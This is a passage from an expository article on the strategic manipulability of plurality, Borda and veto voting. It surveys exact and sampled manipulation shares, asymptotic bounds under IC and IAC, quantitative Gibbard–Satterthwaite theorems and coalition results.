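The Borda formula on that list comes from Favardin and colleagues, who broke ties alphabetically. They also derived one for the Copeland method, which scores each candidate by pairwise contests won minus contests lost. The share of elections open to manipulation was always substantially higher under Borda than under Copeland, although a voter can manipulate some elections under Copeland but not under Borda. They had no general Borda formula for coalitions and calculated only small cases. Pritchard and Wilson credit the plurality formula to a 1999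 paper by Dominique Lepelley and Boniface Mbih.

Most of the earlier figures came from random samples under IC. Nitzan (1985), in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, found that larger electorates are harder for one voter to manipulate once they pass a certain size, but that this does not always hold for smaller ones. Under plurality, for example, the exact share of elections that one voter can manipulate is 0 with three voters, 0.370 with five, 0.247 with six and 0.462 with seven.

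Nitzan also found that changing one voter's preferences alters the winner more often under Borda than under plurality, but that Borda is reliably easier to manipulate only if there are few enough voters. In the exact IC figures, Borda can be manipulated more often than plurality with two, three and six voters, and less often with four, five and seven to 12. In a 1993 study that also sampled elections under IC, Jerry Kelly compared Borda with classes of rules that satisfy given conditions.

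Smith (1999), in *Manipulability measures of common social choice functions*, also used random samples but got lower shares for Borda than Pritchard and Wilson did. Smith's share was 0.232 against their 0.317 with 11 voters, and 0.116 against 0.170 with 50. If the samples were large, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference, since Ivanov puts the precision of a million-profile sample at about 0.001. Pritchard and Wilson attribute the difference to alphabetical tie-breaking and say that random tie-breaking always gives the higher share. That is not true of the smallest electorates, since plurality with three voters has a share of 1/6 under alphabetical tie-breaking and zero under random tie-breaking.

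For larger electorates their explanation is plausible. With random tie-breaking, one voter can exploit a tie between two candidates or a one-point lead for either of them. With a fixed order, one voter cannot exploit a one-point lead for the candidate the order favours, because a tie would still elect that candidate. That leaves two of the three exploitable margins, so Smith's figures should be roughly two thirds of Pritchard and Wilson's. They are 73% of Pritchard and Wilson's with 11 voters and 68% with 50.

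Pritchard and Wilson say that a 1999 study by Fuad Aleskerov and Eldaniz Kurbanov used random sampling, while Ivanov writes that it generated all possible profiles for three to five candidates and 3 to 10 voters. It cannot have done so for every election size, since five candidates and ten voters give about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> profiles. But its figures for plurality, Borda and veto with three candidates and three or four voters match a later full count, so at least those figures are probably exact.

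Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2011) made that later count in *An individual manipulability of positional voting rules*. For three, four and five voters, they tried every false ballot for every voter in every profile, and for larger electorates they used samples. One of their tests for manipulation uses a cautious standard for when a voter prefers one set of tied winners to another. With that test, their shares for three and four voters match Pritchard and Wilson's to four decimals for all three rules. Because one program checked profiles and the other checked voting situations, this agreement makes an error in either unlikely.

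Recent work has extended both approaches. *On the algorithms of exact estimations of manipulability of social choice rules* (Ivanov, 2022) covers ways to compute exact figures for three candidates. Ivanov's 2023 samples include elections with up to 10,000 voters. *Strategic manipulability of self-selective social choice rules* gives exact relations for plurality, Borda and Copeland, but only when the rule would choose itself if voters used it to choose among voting rules. This condition makes manipulation much rarer, so the results are not comparable with the shares above.

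### Four candidates

A fourth candidate makes a full count much harder. With 12 voters, there are 6,188 voting situations for three candidates and about 834 million for four, which is more than for 150 voters and three candidates. Aleskerov and colleagues checked every four-candidate profile for up to five voters, nearly eight million in the largest case, and sampled beyond that. In *Further Results on the Manipulability of Social Choice Rules* (2021), Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues returned to single-voter manipulation under IC with three and four candidates, and in some cases five.

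The exact four-candidate shares for the smallest electorates can be worked out by hand. The table uses IC, random tie-breaking and stochastic dominance, as before.

| Rule and electorate | Three candidates | Four candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda, two voters | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Veto, three voters | 1/9 | 5/8 |
| Plurality, four voters | 1/3 | 27/64 |

Under plurality, one of four voters can still manipulate the election only if first places split two, one and one, and at least one of the two lone voters prefers the other's favourite to the leader. The chance of this preference is still 3/4, but adding a fourth candidate raises the chance of the split from 4/9 to 9/16. The chance that a voter can manipulate the election is therefore 9/16 × 3/4 = 27/64.

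For Borda, suppose the first of two voters has the ranking abcd. If the second voter also ranks a first, a wins and neither voter wants a different result. The second voter ranks another candidate first in 18 of the 24 possible rankings, and in 12 of those 18 at least one of the two voters can manipulate. For example, if the second voter's ranking is cabd, a wins with five points to c's four. By reporting cdba instead, the second voter cuts a to three points, and c wins outright with four. With three candidates, a single voter could at most have forced a tie.

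Of the three rules, veto changes most. Three voters can put at most three of the four candidates last, so at least one candidate keeps the full three points, and often more than one does. If all three voters put the same candidate last, which has probability 1/16, the other three tie, and any voter can improve the tie-breaking draw by putting their least favorite of those three last instead. If two voters put d last and one puts c last, a and b tie with three points each. Either voter who put d last can break the tie by putting a or b last instead, since d then has only two points. A two-to-one split like this has probability 9/16. There is a single leader only when the voters put three different candidates last, and then no voter can benefit from unseating that leader.

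In Nitzan's samples, increasing the number of candidates while keeping the number of voters fixed gave a single voter more opportunity to manipulate under both Borda and plurality.

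## What happens as the number of voters grows?

Under IC, one voter can manipulate plurality in 40% of elections with 12 voters and in 17% with 150. The share keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so quadrupling the electorate roughly halves it. The shares for Borda and veto are different but fall at the same rate. If one candidate is clearly ahead among voters in general, the share falls much faster.

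### Where the square root comes from

With three candidates, one strategic voter can change the winner only when the leaders are tied or one point apart. Under IC, each voter is as likely to prefer a to b as b to a, so the gap between the two candidates' scores behaves like a random walk. Each ballot raises the gap slightly, lowers it slightly or leaves it unchanged, and most of these steps cancel out.

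As the number of voters n grows, candidates' scores grow in proportion to n, but the typical gap between two candidates grows only in proportion to √n. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, prove this for every positional rule. With 10,000 voters under plurality, a and b each get about 3,333 votes, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 82. Hundreds of different gaps are then reasonably likely, and only three of them (a tie, or a one-point lead for either candidate) could let one voter manipulate the result. With 40,000 voters the standard deviation doubles, so each of those three gaps is half as likely.

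### Voters who resemble their neighbours

Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, turned this idea into a proof for positional rules with any number of candidates. It has four steps:

1. Every ranking is equally likely, so each ballot adds zero on average to the gap between a and b.
2. By the central limit theorem, the gap divided by √n approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and some standard deviation σ.
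3. A coalition of k voters can reverse the order of a and b only if the gap is at most k times the difference in points between first and last place.
4. The normal curve is never higher than 1/(σ√(2π)), so the chance of a gap that small is at most about k(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>m</sub>)/(σ√(2πn)), where s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>m</sub> are the points for first and last place.

The voters don't have to be independent. Baharad and Neeman place them in a line and let each voter's ranking depend on the neighbours' rankings, as long as the dependence fades quickly enough with distance. A version of the central limit theorem still applies, but σ² then includes the covariance between each ballot and all the others. If neighbours tend to agree, σ is larger and close results are rarer. In one of their examples, the covariance halves with every step along the line, which triples σ² and would lower the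 bound by a factor of √3.

IAC is not a case of this kind, although Baharad and Neeman suspected it might be. They describe it as an urn that starts with one ball for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and puts it back with another ball of the same kind. With three candidates, any two voters then hold the same ranking with probability 2/7, instead of the 1/6 for independent voters. This correlation does not weaken as voters get farther apart in the line, so the proof does not apply.

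Step 4 also has a problem. The central limit theorem gives the chance that the gap falls within a range that widens in proportion to √n, but the range that matters to a manipulator stays a few points wide. Xia (2022) points out in *The Impact of a Coalition* that the error in such theorems can be of order 1/√n, as large as the probability being estimated. Other proofs avoid this problem and show that the rate is correct under IC.

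Baharad and Neeman's figures for Borda look low compared with the exact ones. With three candidates and ten voters besides the manipulator, they report that an agent can manipulate 16.5% of profiles, whereas the exact manipulable share with 11 voters is 31.7%. Their figure falls to 10.1% with 30 other voters and 7.9% with 50.

The two figures measure different things. Baharad and Neeman consider one agent and one pair of candidates, and calculate how often the other ballots leave that pair close enough for the agent to matter. The manipulable share covers all voters and all pairs. (The printed 16.5% is the chance that the agent's preferred candidate is exactly one or two points behind. Their stated condition also allows a tie, which would raise it to 25.3%.)

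They conclude that strategic voting is of secondary importance even in fairly small groups, which is hard to reconcile with a manipulable share of almost a third. Their argument is stronger for large groups, where even a small effort to work out a false ballot could outweigh the very small chance of benefiting from it.

### The constants for three candidates

How large is the share for a given n? The estimates below come from a short calculation, not from a published source. They assume IC and random tie-breaking, and multiply four numbers:

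- **The chance of any one small gap between two given candidates.** This is about 1/√(2πvn), where v is the variance that each ballot adds to the gap. Under plurality and veto, a ballot moves the gap by +1, −1 or 0 with equal chance, so v = 2/3. Under Borda, it moves the gap by one point with probability 2/3 and by two points with probability 1/3, so v = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.
- **The number of gaps that one voter can exploit.** There are three: −1, 0 and 1.
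- **The number of pairs that could be in the lead.** With three candidates, there are three.
- **The chance that the third candidate is behind the other two.** When two candidates are almost level, this is about 1/2.

In a large electorate somebody almost certainly has the right ranking to take advantage, so

manipulable share ≈ 3 × 3 × 1/2 × 1/√(2πvn) = 4.5/√(2πvn).

This comes to about 2.20/√n for plurality and veto and 1.27/√n for Borda. Borda's share is smaller by a factor of √3 because its scores spread out more, but one voter can still shift the gap by only one point.

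With 150 voters, the formula gives 0.180 for both plurality and veto, and 0.104 for Borda. The exact figures are 0.168 for plurality, 0.141 for veto and 0.101 for Borda, so the estimate is close for Borda, 7% too high for plurality and 27% too high for veto. The formula is not useful for a small committee. With 12 voters, it gives 0.63 for plurality, but the true share is 0.40.

Veto approaches its limit slowly because one voter can manipulate it only if the third candidate is at least two points behind the runner-up. This condition hardly matters in a very large electorate, where the third candidate is usually much further back, but among elections with two close leaders, the chance of a close three-way contest also falls only as 1/√n. When n is divisible by three, the next term in the approximation subtracts about 5.8/n from the estimate for veto and 1.7/n from the estimate for plurality.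 At 150 voters, the corrected estimates are 0.141 for veto and 0.169 for plurality. The simple formula comes within 5% for plurality at about 230 voters and for veto at about 2,800.

Breaking ties in a fixed order rules out one of the three gaps, so the constants fall by a third, to about 1.47 and 0.85. For Borda with 50 voters, this gives 0.120, close to Smith's 0.116.

The same method with random tie-breaking gives a voter picked in advance a much smaller chance of being able to manipulate the result. The chance is about 0.49/√n under plurality and veto and 0.56/√n under Borda, or 4.0% and 4.6% with 150 voters. It is higher under Borda even though Borda's manipulable share is lower. Borda produces fewer close results, but about twice as many voters can take advantage of each one, because both burying and compromising work.

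### Upper and lower bounds

Arkadii Slinko proved in *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules* (2000) that the manipulable share is at most of order 1/√n for all the classical voting rules. His *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* shows that, under IC, a coalition of k voters can manipulate in at most a share Dk/√n of profiles, where D depends on the rule and the number of candidates but not on n or k. The coalition proof covers rules that give a different number of points for each place, such as Borda, but not plurality or veto.

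The proof uses counting and needs no normal approximation. If candidate a is removed from every ballot, there are many ways to put a back. When two different ways produce the same gap between a and b, neither can place a at least as high as the other does on every ballot, because moving a up always widens the gap in a's favour. By a theorem in combinatorics, a set of arrangements in which every pair differs in this way can contain at most a constant times 1/√n of the total. No single value of the gap can therefore occur in more than that share of profiles. Since k voters can change the gap by only a fixed multiple of k points, the number of values that matter grows in proportion to k.

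An upper bound doesn't rule out the share falling faster. For plurality, Slinko ruled this out with a lower bound also of order 1/√n. For Borda and the other positional rules, according to Xia, the best general lower bound for a single voter was still of order 1/n<sup>67</sup>. Xia then proved upper and lower bounds of the same order for every positional rule with whole-number points and a fixed order for breaking ties. Under these rules, the chance that a coalition of at most k voters can manipulate is of order k/√n, until k reaches about √n and the chance is no longer small.

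*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) studies coalitions of c√n voters under a broad class of voting rules. As c increases from zero, the chance that such a coalition can manipulate the election increases smoothly from zero towards one.

Pritchard and Wilson derive the limiting distribution of the size of the smallest coalition that can manipulate an election. With three candidates and n voters, the average size is about 0.49√n under plurality and 0.85√n under Borda, or about 49 and 85 voters in an electorate of 10,000. Under veto, however, no coalition of any size can manipulate the result in about half of large three-candidate elections.

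### When one candidate is clearly ahead

All these results for IC describe an electorate with no overall preference between the candidates. Comfortable wins are much more common under IAC. The leader's margin is typically a sizeable fraction of n, so a margin of about one point has a chance of order 1/n. Slinko proved that, under IAC, k voters can manipulate with probability at most Ck/n, where C depends only on the number of candidates. The exact formula for veto in the previous section approaches 20/(3n), or about 6.7/n, as n grows. With 10,000 voters, one voter could manipulate veto in about 2% of elections under IC but in only 0.07% under IAC.

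The fall is even faster if voters lean towards the same candidate in every election. The Perturbed Culture is a simple model of this, which *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) uses to compare voting rules. Each voter independently has the same fixed ranking, say abc, with probability θ, and otherwise draws a ranking at random as under IC.

Under plurality with three candidates and θ = 0.1, a gets 40% of the first places on average, and b and c get 30% each. With 1,000 voters, a's expected lead is 100 votes, with a standard deviation of about 26. The chance that one voter can manipulate is about 0.007%, compared with 7% under IC. With 10,000 voters, the chance falls to about 10<sup>−33</sup>. The expected lead grows in proportion to n and the random variation only in proportion to √n, so the chance of a close result falls exponentially.

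A large coalition can still change the winner in the same example, because 45% of voters prefer b to a, and if they all vote for b they beat a's 40%. With 1,000 voters, about 100 of the roughly 150 voters with the ranking cba would have to switch to b. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) describes a critical value of θ at which the frequency of coalitional manipulation changes abruptly. The results approach this pattern exponentially fast as the electorate grows. For plurality with three candidates, the critical value is 1/7. Below it, a coalition can almost always manipulate a large election, even though a single voter almost never can.

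Xia covers a much wider range of cases with a semi-random model, which lies between pure chance and the worst case. An imaginary adversary chooses each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set to make manipulation as likely as possible. Every permitted distribution gives each ranking at least a minimum chance. The voters then draw their rankings independently.

How fast the chance of manipulation falls depends on whether the adversary can make the voters' preferences balance out on average. One of Xia's examples has two permitted distributions. In the first, the rankings abc, acb and bca have probability 1/4 each and the other three have probability 1/12 each. The second swaps these probabilities. Neither distribution treats the candidates alike, but if half the voters follow each, every ranking is equally likely on average. The chance that one voter can manipulate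 Borda then falls only as 1/√n. If every mixture of the permitted distributions leaves one candidate clearly ahead, the chance falls exponentially whatever the adversary chooses.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Xia relaxes it by letting a second adversary change a fixed fraction of the ballots after the draw. If those changes can produce a near tie, the worst-case chance of manipulation no longer falls as the electorate grows. A large electorate therefore offers little protection against manipulation if something other than chance keeps pushing the result towards a tie.

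### Does any rule escape?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem allows for rules that voters can manipulate at only a handful of profiles. In one such rule, a fixed candidate, the status quo, wins unless every voter puts the same other candidate first. With three candidates and ten voters under IC, one voter can manipulate this rule in about 0.02% of elections, compared with 32% for Borda. But the status quo almost always wins, whatever the voters want.

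A useful theorem therefore has to exclude rules that are almost dictatorial or almost independent of the ballots. Quantitative versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem do this with a number ε, the smallest fraction of profiles at which the winner would have to change to make the rule fully dictatorial or fully independent of the ballots. The theorems give a minimum chance of manipulation under IC that depends on ε.

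Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) proved such a theorem for three candidates in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*. Suppose one voter in a random profile replaces their ranking with another random one. The probabilities that this benefits the voter, added up over all n voters, come to at least Cε<sup>6</sup>, where C is a constant. At least one voter's probability is therefore at least Cε<sup>6</sup>/n, and so is the manipulable share. For neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike, ε<sup>2</sup> replaces ε<sup>6</sup>, with a different constant.

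For rules in general, C is so small that the result is meaningful only in the limit. Friedgut and colleagues give an alternative lower bound on the sum that is better in practice, about 10<sup>−8</sup>ε<sup>6</sup>/n<sup>6</sup>.

*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covered four or more candidates, but only for neutral rules. A neutral rule cannot break ties by a fixed order of candidates, though it can let a designated voter's ballot break them. The paper proved two bounds, one containing factorials of the number of candidates m and the other a power of m instead. The second is stronger only when there are at least 20 candidates. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed the neutrality condition and covered three or more candidates.

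The table shows what these bounds guarantee for 150 voters. It uses ε = 1, which is higher than any rule can reach, so it overstates the guarantees.

| Theorem | Rules covered | Manipulable share is at least | With 150 voters and ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three candidates | about 10<sup>−8</sup>ε<sup>6</sup>/n<sup>7</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−24</sup> |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Four or more candidates, neutral | ε<sup>2</sup>/(2n<sup>3</sup>m<sup>6</sup>(m!)<sup>2</sup>) | 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> (four candidates) |
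| Mossel and Rácz | Three or more candidates | ε<sup>15</sup>/(10<sup>39</sup>n<sup>67</sup>m<sup>166</sup>) | 10<sup>−264</sup> (three candidates) |

Borda's actual share with three candidates and 150 voters is 0.10, and a fourth candidate raises it. The guarantees are too far below this to be useful for estimating how often anyone could manipulate a particular election. Mossel and Rácz state that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimize them.

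The theorems were meant to settle a different question, which is whether elections might be protected by the difficulty of computing a manipulation, as Bartholdi and colleagues hoped. If the chance of manipulation shrinks only as a power of n and m, a computer can find manipulations by trying random changes to random voters' ballots. Isaksson and colleagues therefore conclude that computational difficulty cannot hide manipulation completely. Friedgut and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that real votes are far from uniformly random, and that perhaps only a few voters could find a manipulation easily.

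Xia (2021), in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, proved a much stronger result for rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Condorcet winner is the candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Under IC, the manipulable share of such a rule cannot fall faster than 1/√n, and several well-known rules of this kind, including Copeland, achieve that rate. Plurality, Borda and veto sometimes fail to elect the Condorcet winner, so the theorem does not cover them, but their shares fall at the same rate. Switching from one of them to Copeland can therefore reduce the share by a constant factor, but cannot make it fall at a faster rate as the number of voters grows.

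Not every rule becomes safer as the electorate grows. Baharad and Neeman describe a rule for three candidates and an odd number of voters that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it elects candidate a if the number of voters who rank a first is even, and candidate b if that number is odd. Under IC, about 8.8% of large elections have no Condorcet winner, and they note that a single voter can manipulate the result in all of those elections, however many others vote.

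## Which of the three rules is hardest for one voter to manipulate?

Borda is the hardest to manipulate if any voter can be the manipulator, but plurality and veto are harder for one voter picked in advance. With three candidates and 150 voters under IC, at least one voter can manipulate Borda in 10% of elections, compared with 14% for veto and 17% for plurality. Borda also has the lowest share under IAC. A voter picked in advance can manipulate Borda about 4.6% of the time, compared with about 4.0% for plurality or veto. The chance is higher under Borda because about twice as many voters can exploit each close result.

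The ranking changes again with larger coalitions, more candidates and other models of preferences. Adding less familiar rules also changes it. Under IAC with 150 voters, Pritchard and Wilson found a slightly lower share for a rule that gives 3, 1 and 0 points (0.0197) than for Borda (0.0203). They conjecture that the best rule under IAC in large electorates is neither plurality nor Borda, and that it makes second place worth at most half as much as first.

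### Saari's case for Borda

Saari (1990), in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, compared all positional rules at once by geometry, where earlier authors had simulated a few of them. For three candidates, his measure works as follows:

1. Pick two candidates, a and b, and suppose that a strategic voter wants b to finish ahead of a. Every pair is equally likely to be the target.
2. Such a voter has the ranking bac, bca or cba. A bca voter already gives b the largest possible advantage. The other two can do the same by reporting bca. Treat these two kinds of manipulator as equally likely, and average the effects of their lies.
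3. Find the proportion of voting situations in which this average lie moves b from level with a, or behind, to ahead.

Under this measure, all divisions of the electorate among the six rankings of three candidates are equally likely, which in a large electorate is the same as the impartial anonymous culture (IAC) assumption. The measure also covers small groups of manipulators, and Saari suggests that the conclusions hold if the group makes up less than about a twentieth of the voters.

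He concludes that Borda is the least susceptible rule with three candidates. With four, it is "vote for two", which gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates. With five, it is the rule that gives 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, and with six, it is roughly 6, 6, 5, 1, 0 and 0. As the number of candidates grows further, the least susceptible rule appears to approach Borda again. Plurality and veto are always tied as the most susceptible. For three, four and five candidates, the same rules are least susceptible when he counts only contests for first place.

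Saari treats each possible electorate as a point in space, with one coordinate for the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. A voting rule divides this space into regions, one for each order of finish. A few voters can change the result only if the electorate lies close to a boundary, so a larger boundary gives them more opportunities to do so. Symmetrical shapes have less boundary for their size, as a square has a shorter perimeter than any other rectangle of the same area. Borda's points go down in equal steps, which makes its regions more symmetrical. Saari argues that this more than makes up for the greater influence that Borda gives a strategic voter.

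With three candidates, it does not. The following calculation is not from a published source, but it is easy to check. Under plurality, only the cba voter can shift the gap between a and b by lying, and under veto only the bac voter can. Each can shift it by one point, so the average lie shifts it by half a point. Under Borda, both voters can shift the gap by one point, so the average is a full point. In a large electorate of n voters under IAC, the chance of any given small gap between a and b is about 5/(4n) under plurality and veto, and 25/(36n) under Borda.

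Close contests are therefore 5/9 as common under Borda as under plurality or veto, but the average lie has twice the effect. By Saari's own measure, this makes Borda the most susceptible of the three, at 10/9 the level of the other two.

Published results support these chances. Pritchard and Wilson find that, with a fixed order for breaking ties, the share of elections one voter can manipulate under Borda approaches 25/(12n). The calculation gives the same figure by multiplying three pairs of candidates, two exploitable gaps for each pair, a 1/2 chance that the third candidate is behind, and 25/(36n) for each gap. It also reproduces their plurality figure of 55/(18n), using an 11/27 chance that the third candidate is behind.

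Saari's proof miscalculates the size of the boundary because the list of corner points he uses leaves out two, whose positions depend on how much a second place is worth. His proof for more candidates also assumes that the corresponding corners are the same for every rule, so his results for four, five and six candidates lack a valid proof too. Pritchard and Wilson cite the three-candidate result as established.

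Pritchard and Wilson object to the definition of manipulation because lifting b above a doesn't help the voter if c overtakes both. The objection matters less in a large electorate, where even close results are rarely three-way contests.

Saari also considered unequal numbers of bac and cba manipulators, and concluded that every positional rule for three candidates is the least susceptible one for some mix of the two. Plurality is least susceptible if all the manipulators are bac voters, because they can achieve nothing under it, and the same is true of veto if they are all cba voters.

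But no mix makes Borda the hardest of the three to manipulate. Plurality's susceptibility is 5/(4n) times the fraction of manipulators who are cba voters, and veto's is 5/(4n) times the fraction who are bac voters. One of these fractions is at most a half, so at least one of the two rules has a susceptibility of no more than 0.625/n, while Borda's is always 0.694/n.

The broader claim does hold for these three rules, since each is favoured by some distribution of preferences. In the ten-voter election in which plurality, Borda and veto each chose a different winner, Borda was the only rule that no single voter could manipulate. If every electorate looked like that one, Borda would be the best choice. Saari gives similar examples for the other two rules. When two candidates are known in advance to be close, plurality is the safest rule if nobody ranks the third candidate first, and veto is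 the safest if nobody ranks the third candidate last. Saari therefore distrusts claims about manipulability that rest on a few examples or on special assumptions about the voters.

### From one voter to a coalition

The table gives Pritchard and Wilson's figures for three candidates and 150 voters. Only the one-voter row shows the manipulable share. The other rows show the chance that some coalition of up to the stated size can manipulate the election.

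| Coalition of at most | Plurality, IAC | Borda, IAC | Veto, IAC | Plurality, IC | Borda, IC | Veto, IC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 voter | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 0.141 |
| 10 voters | 0.157 | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.819 | 0.591 | 0.408 |
| 20 voters | 0.232 | 0.254 | 0.396 | 0.975 | 0.874 | 0.413 |
| 50 voters | 0.289 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.413 |
| Any size | 0.292 | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.413 |

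Under IAC, Borda is safer than plurality against coalitions of up to ten voters, but not against coalitions of up to 20. Plurality has an advantage against large coalitions because nobody can unseat a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first. In large three-candidate elections under IAC, the probability that some candidate has such a majority is 9/16.

Under Borda, strategic voters can defeat a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Suppose 55 voters have the ranking abc and 45 have bac. If everyone votes sincerely, a wins under both plurality and Borda. The 45 can't change the plurality result, because a has 55 first-place votes. Under Borda, a leads b by 155 points to 145, but if 11 of the bac voters report bca instead, b wins by 145 to 144.

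Under IC, veto rather than plurality overtakes Borda as the hardest rule to manipulate. A coalition of at most ten can manipulate veto in 41% of elections and Borda in 59%. Allowing larger coalitions makes almost no difference under veto, because a coalition of any size can't help a runner-up whose score is not above the three candidates' average. Some coalition can almost always manipulate plurality and Borda, so the difference between them in the bottom row (0.982 and 0.996) has little practical meaning.

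Saari expected Borda to do badly against large, coordinated groups, because each member has more influence on the gap. He contrasted his conclusions with simulations by Nitzan and by John Chamberlin, which he saw as measuring large-scale manipulation. Nitzan's manipulators were single voters, but what Saari counted as large-scale depends on the manipulators' share of the electorate. One voter in a committee of three is a third of the electorate, so Saari's results do not apply to a committee that small.

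### More candidates

With m candidates, a Borda voter can shift the gap between two of them by up to m−2 points, compared with one point under plurality or veto. But the gap also varies much more under Borda. Under IC, the change from one random ballot has a standard deviation of √(m(m+1)/6) under Borda and √(2/m) under plurality and veto. With ten candidates, these are 4.3 and 0.45 points.

Dividing the largest shift by this standard deviation puts the rules on a common scale. The table also includes "vote for half", which gives one point to each of a voter's top m/2 (rounded down) candidates. With three candidates this is plurality, and with four it is the "vote for two" that Saari favoured.

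| Candidates | Plurality and veto | Borda | Vote for half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 1.87 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 2.15 | 1.38 |

In a large electorate under IC, with a fixed order for breaking ties, the chance that somebody can manipulate is roughly proportional to these ratios. Borda beats plurality and veto for any number of candidates. It also beats "vote for half" with four candidates, but not with five or more. (A random draw adds one exploitable gap under every rule, which matters less under Borda because it already has more of them.)

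Pritchard and Slinko found the change at the same point for coalitions in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*. They studied the average size of a "threshold" coalition, the group needed to lift one candidate above another, regardless of the other candidates. In large electorates, this group is largest under Borda with three or four candidates, and under "vote for half" with five or more.

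Pritchard and Wilson reach a similar result for coalitions that have to change the winner. They say that one rule dominates another if, in the limit of a large electorate under IC, it is at least as resistant to coalitions of every size. Both Borda and veto dominate plurality. No rule dominates veto, because only under veto can it be impossible for a coalition to change the winner, however large the coalition is, though this advantage almost disappears with six candidates. No rule dominates Borda with three or four candidates, but "vote for half" does with five or more. With exactly five, all the positional rules they compare are about equally manipulable.

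These results assume many more voters than candidates. When a small committee chooses from a long list, Borda is much easier to manipulate. Dey and Narahari (2013) prove in *Asymptotic collusion-proofness of voting rules* that, under IC with a fixed number of voters n, the fraction of Borda elections that are manipulable approaches 1 as the number of candidates m grows. They call an election manipulable if one extra voter, with some possible true ranking, could gain by misreporting it.

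Suppose two candidates are both among the top l places on every ballot. Each is then at most n(l−1) points short of the highest possible score, so the winner leads at least one rival by no more than that. If n(l−1) is less than m, the rival is close enough for an extra voter to exploit, apart from a few special cases. To show that two such candidates usually exist, Dey and Narahari set l equal to λm<sup>1−1/n</sup> for a constant λ. The number of candidates in everybody's top l then averages about λ<sup>n</sup>, and the chance of at least two approaches

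1 − (1 + λ<sup>n</sup>)e<sup>−λ<sup>n</sup></sup>.

With three voters and λ = 2, this is 99.7%. Increasing λ brings it arbitrarily close to 100%, and n(l−1) is still below m if there are enough candidates.

For plurality, Dey and Narahari's answer depends on how ties are broken. With many candidates and few voters, almost every voter has a different favourite, so the leaders have one vote each. An extra voter can bring any other candidate level with them. If the tie-break favours the extra voter, that candidate wins and there is no reason to lie, so the manipulable fraction approaches zero. If it goes against the extra voter, voting for an existing leader can be better, so plurality does not become strategyproof. Veto does not become strategyproof either, because most candidates tie with no last-place votes, and an extra voter who dislikes the one chosen by the fixed tie-breaking order can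 vote against it.

The results look different when the voter is already part of the election, ties are broken at random, and outcomes are compared by stochastic dominance. The table gives the exact manipulable shares under IC, counted by hand in the same way as the earlier four-candidate figures.

| Rule and electorate | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
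| Plurality, four voters | 0.333 | 0.422 | 0.432 | 0.324 |
| Borda, two voters | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.876 |
| Veto, two voters | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Veto, three voters | 0.111 | 0.625 | 0.520 | 0.280 |

Under Borda with two voters, either can make any candidate win outright except the one the other ranks last. One voter can therefore manipulate most elections in which the two have different favourites, and with many candidates they nearly always do. Under plurality and veto, the share of elections that one voter can manipulate eventually falls towards zero as candidates are added. Once the voters all have different favourites, a plurality voter who switches to another candidate removes their favourite from the tie-break draw. Under veto, once they all have different least favourites, a voter who votes against somebody else lets their own least favourite into the draw. For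 plurality with two or three voters, the share is zero for any number of candidates.

### Comparing the rules one election at a time

All these rankings depend on a model of how likely each profile is. Teplova and Ianovski tried to avoid this with a test that Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez had developed for matching systems such as school admissions. By this test, one rule is at least as manipulable as another if some voter can manipulate the first at every profile where some voter can manipulate the second. A ranking of two voting rules established this way would hold under any model of preferences.

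The test covered two families of rules, k-approval and truncated Borda. Under k-approval, each of a voter's top k candidates gets one point. With m candidates, plurality is therefore 1-approval and veto is (m−1)-approval. Under truncated Borda, first place earns k points, second place k−1, and so on down to zero. Plurality is the case k = 1, and ordinary Borda is k = m−1.

No two k-approval rules can be ranked in this way, whatever the number of voters and candidates. With three or more voters, no two truncated Borda rules can be ranked either. With two voters, truncated Borda rules become more manipulable as k increases, but the ordinary Borda rule does not fit into this order. These results all assume that ties are broken in a fixed order. They show that plurality cannot be ranked against veto or Borda, but they do not cover Borda against veto.

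Three elections with ten voters and three candidates settle all three comparisons between the rules under random tie-breaking. In each election, a single voter can manipulate only one of the rules.

| Voters' rankings | The only rule one voter can manipulate | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 abc, 4 bca, 1 cba | Plurality | The cba voter votes for b, who ties with a |
| 6 abc, 1 bac, 3 bca | Borda | An abc voter reports acb, and a ties with b |
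| 10 abc | Veto | Any voter ranks b last, which breaks a tie in favour of a |

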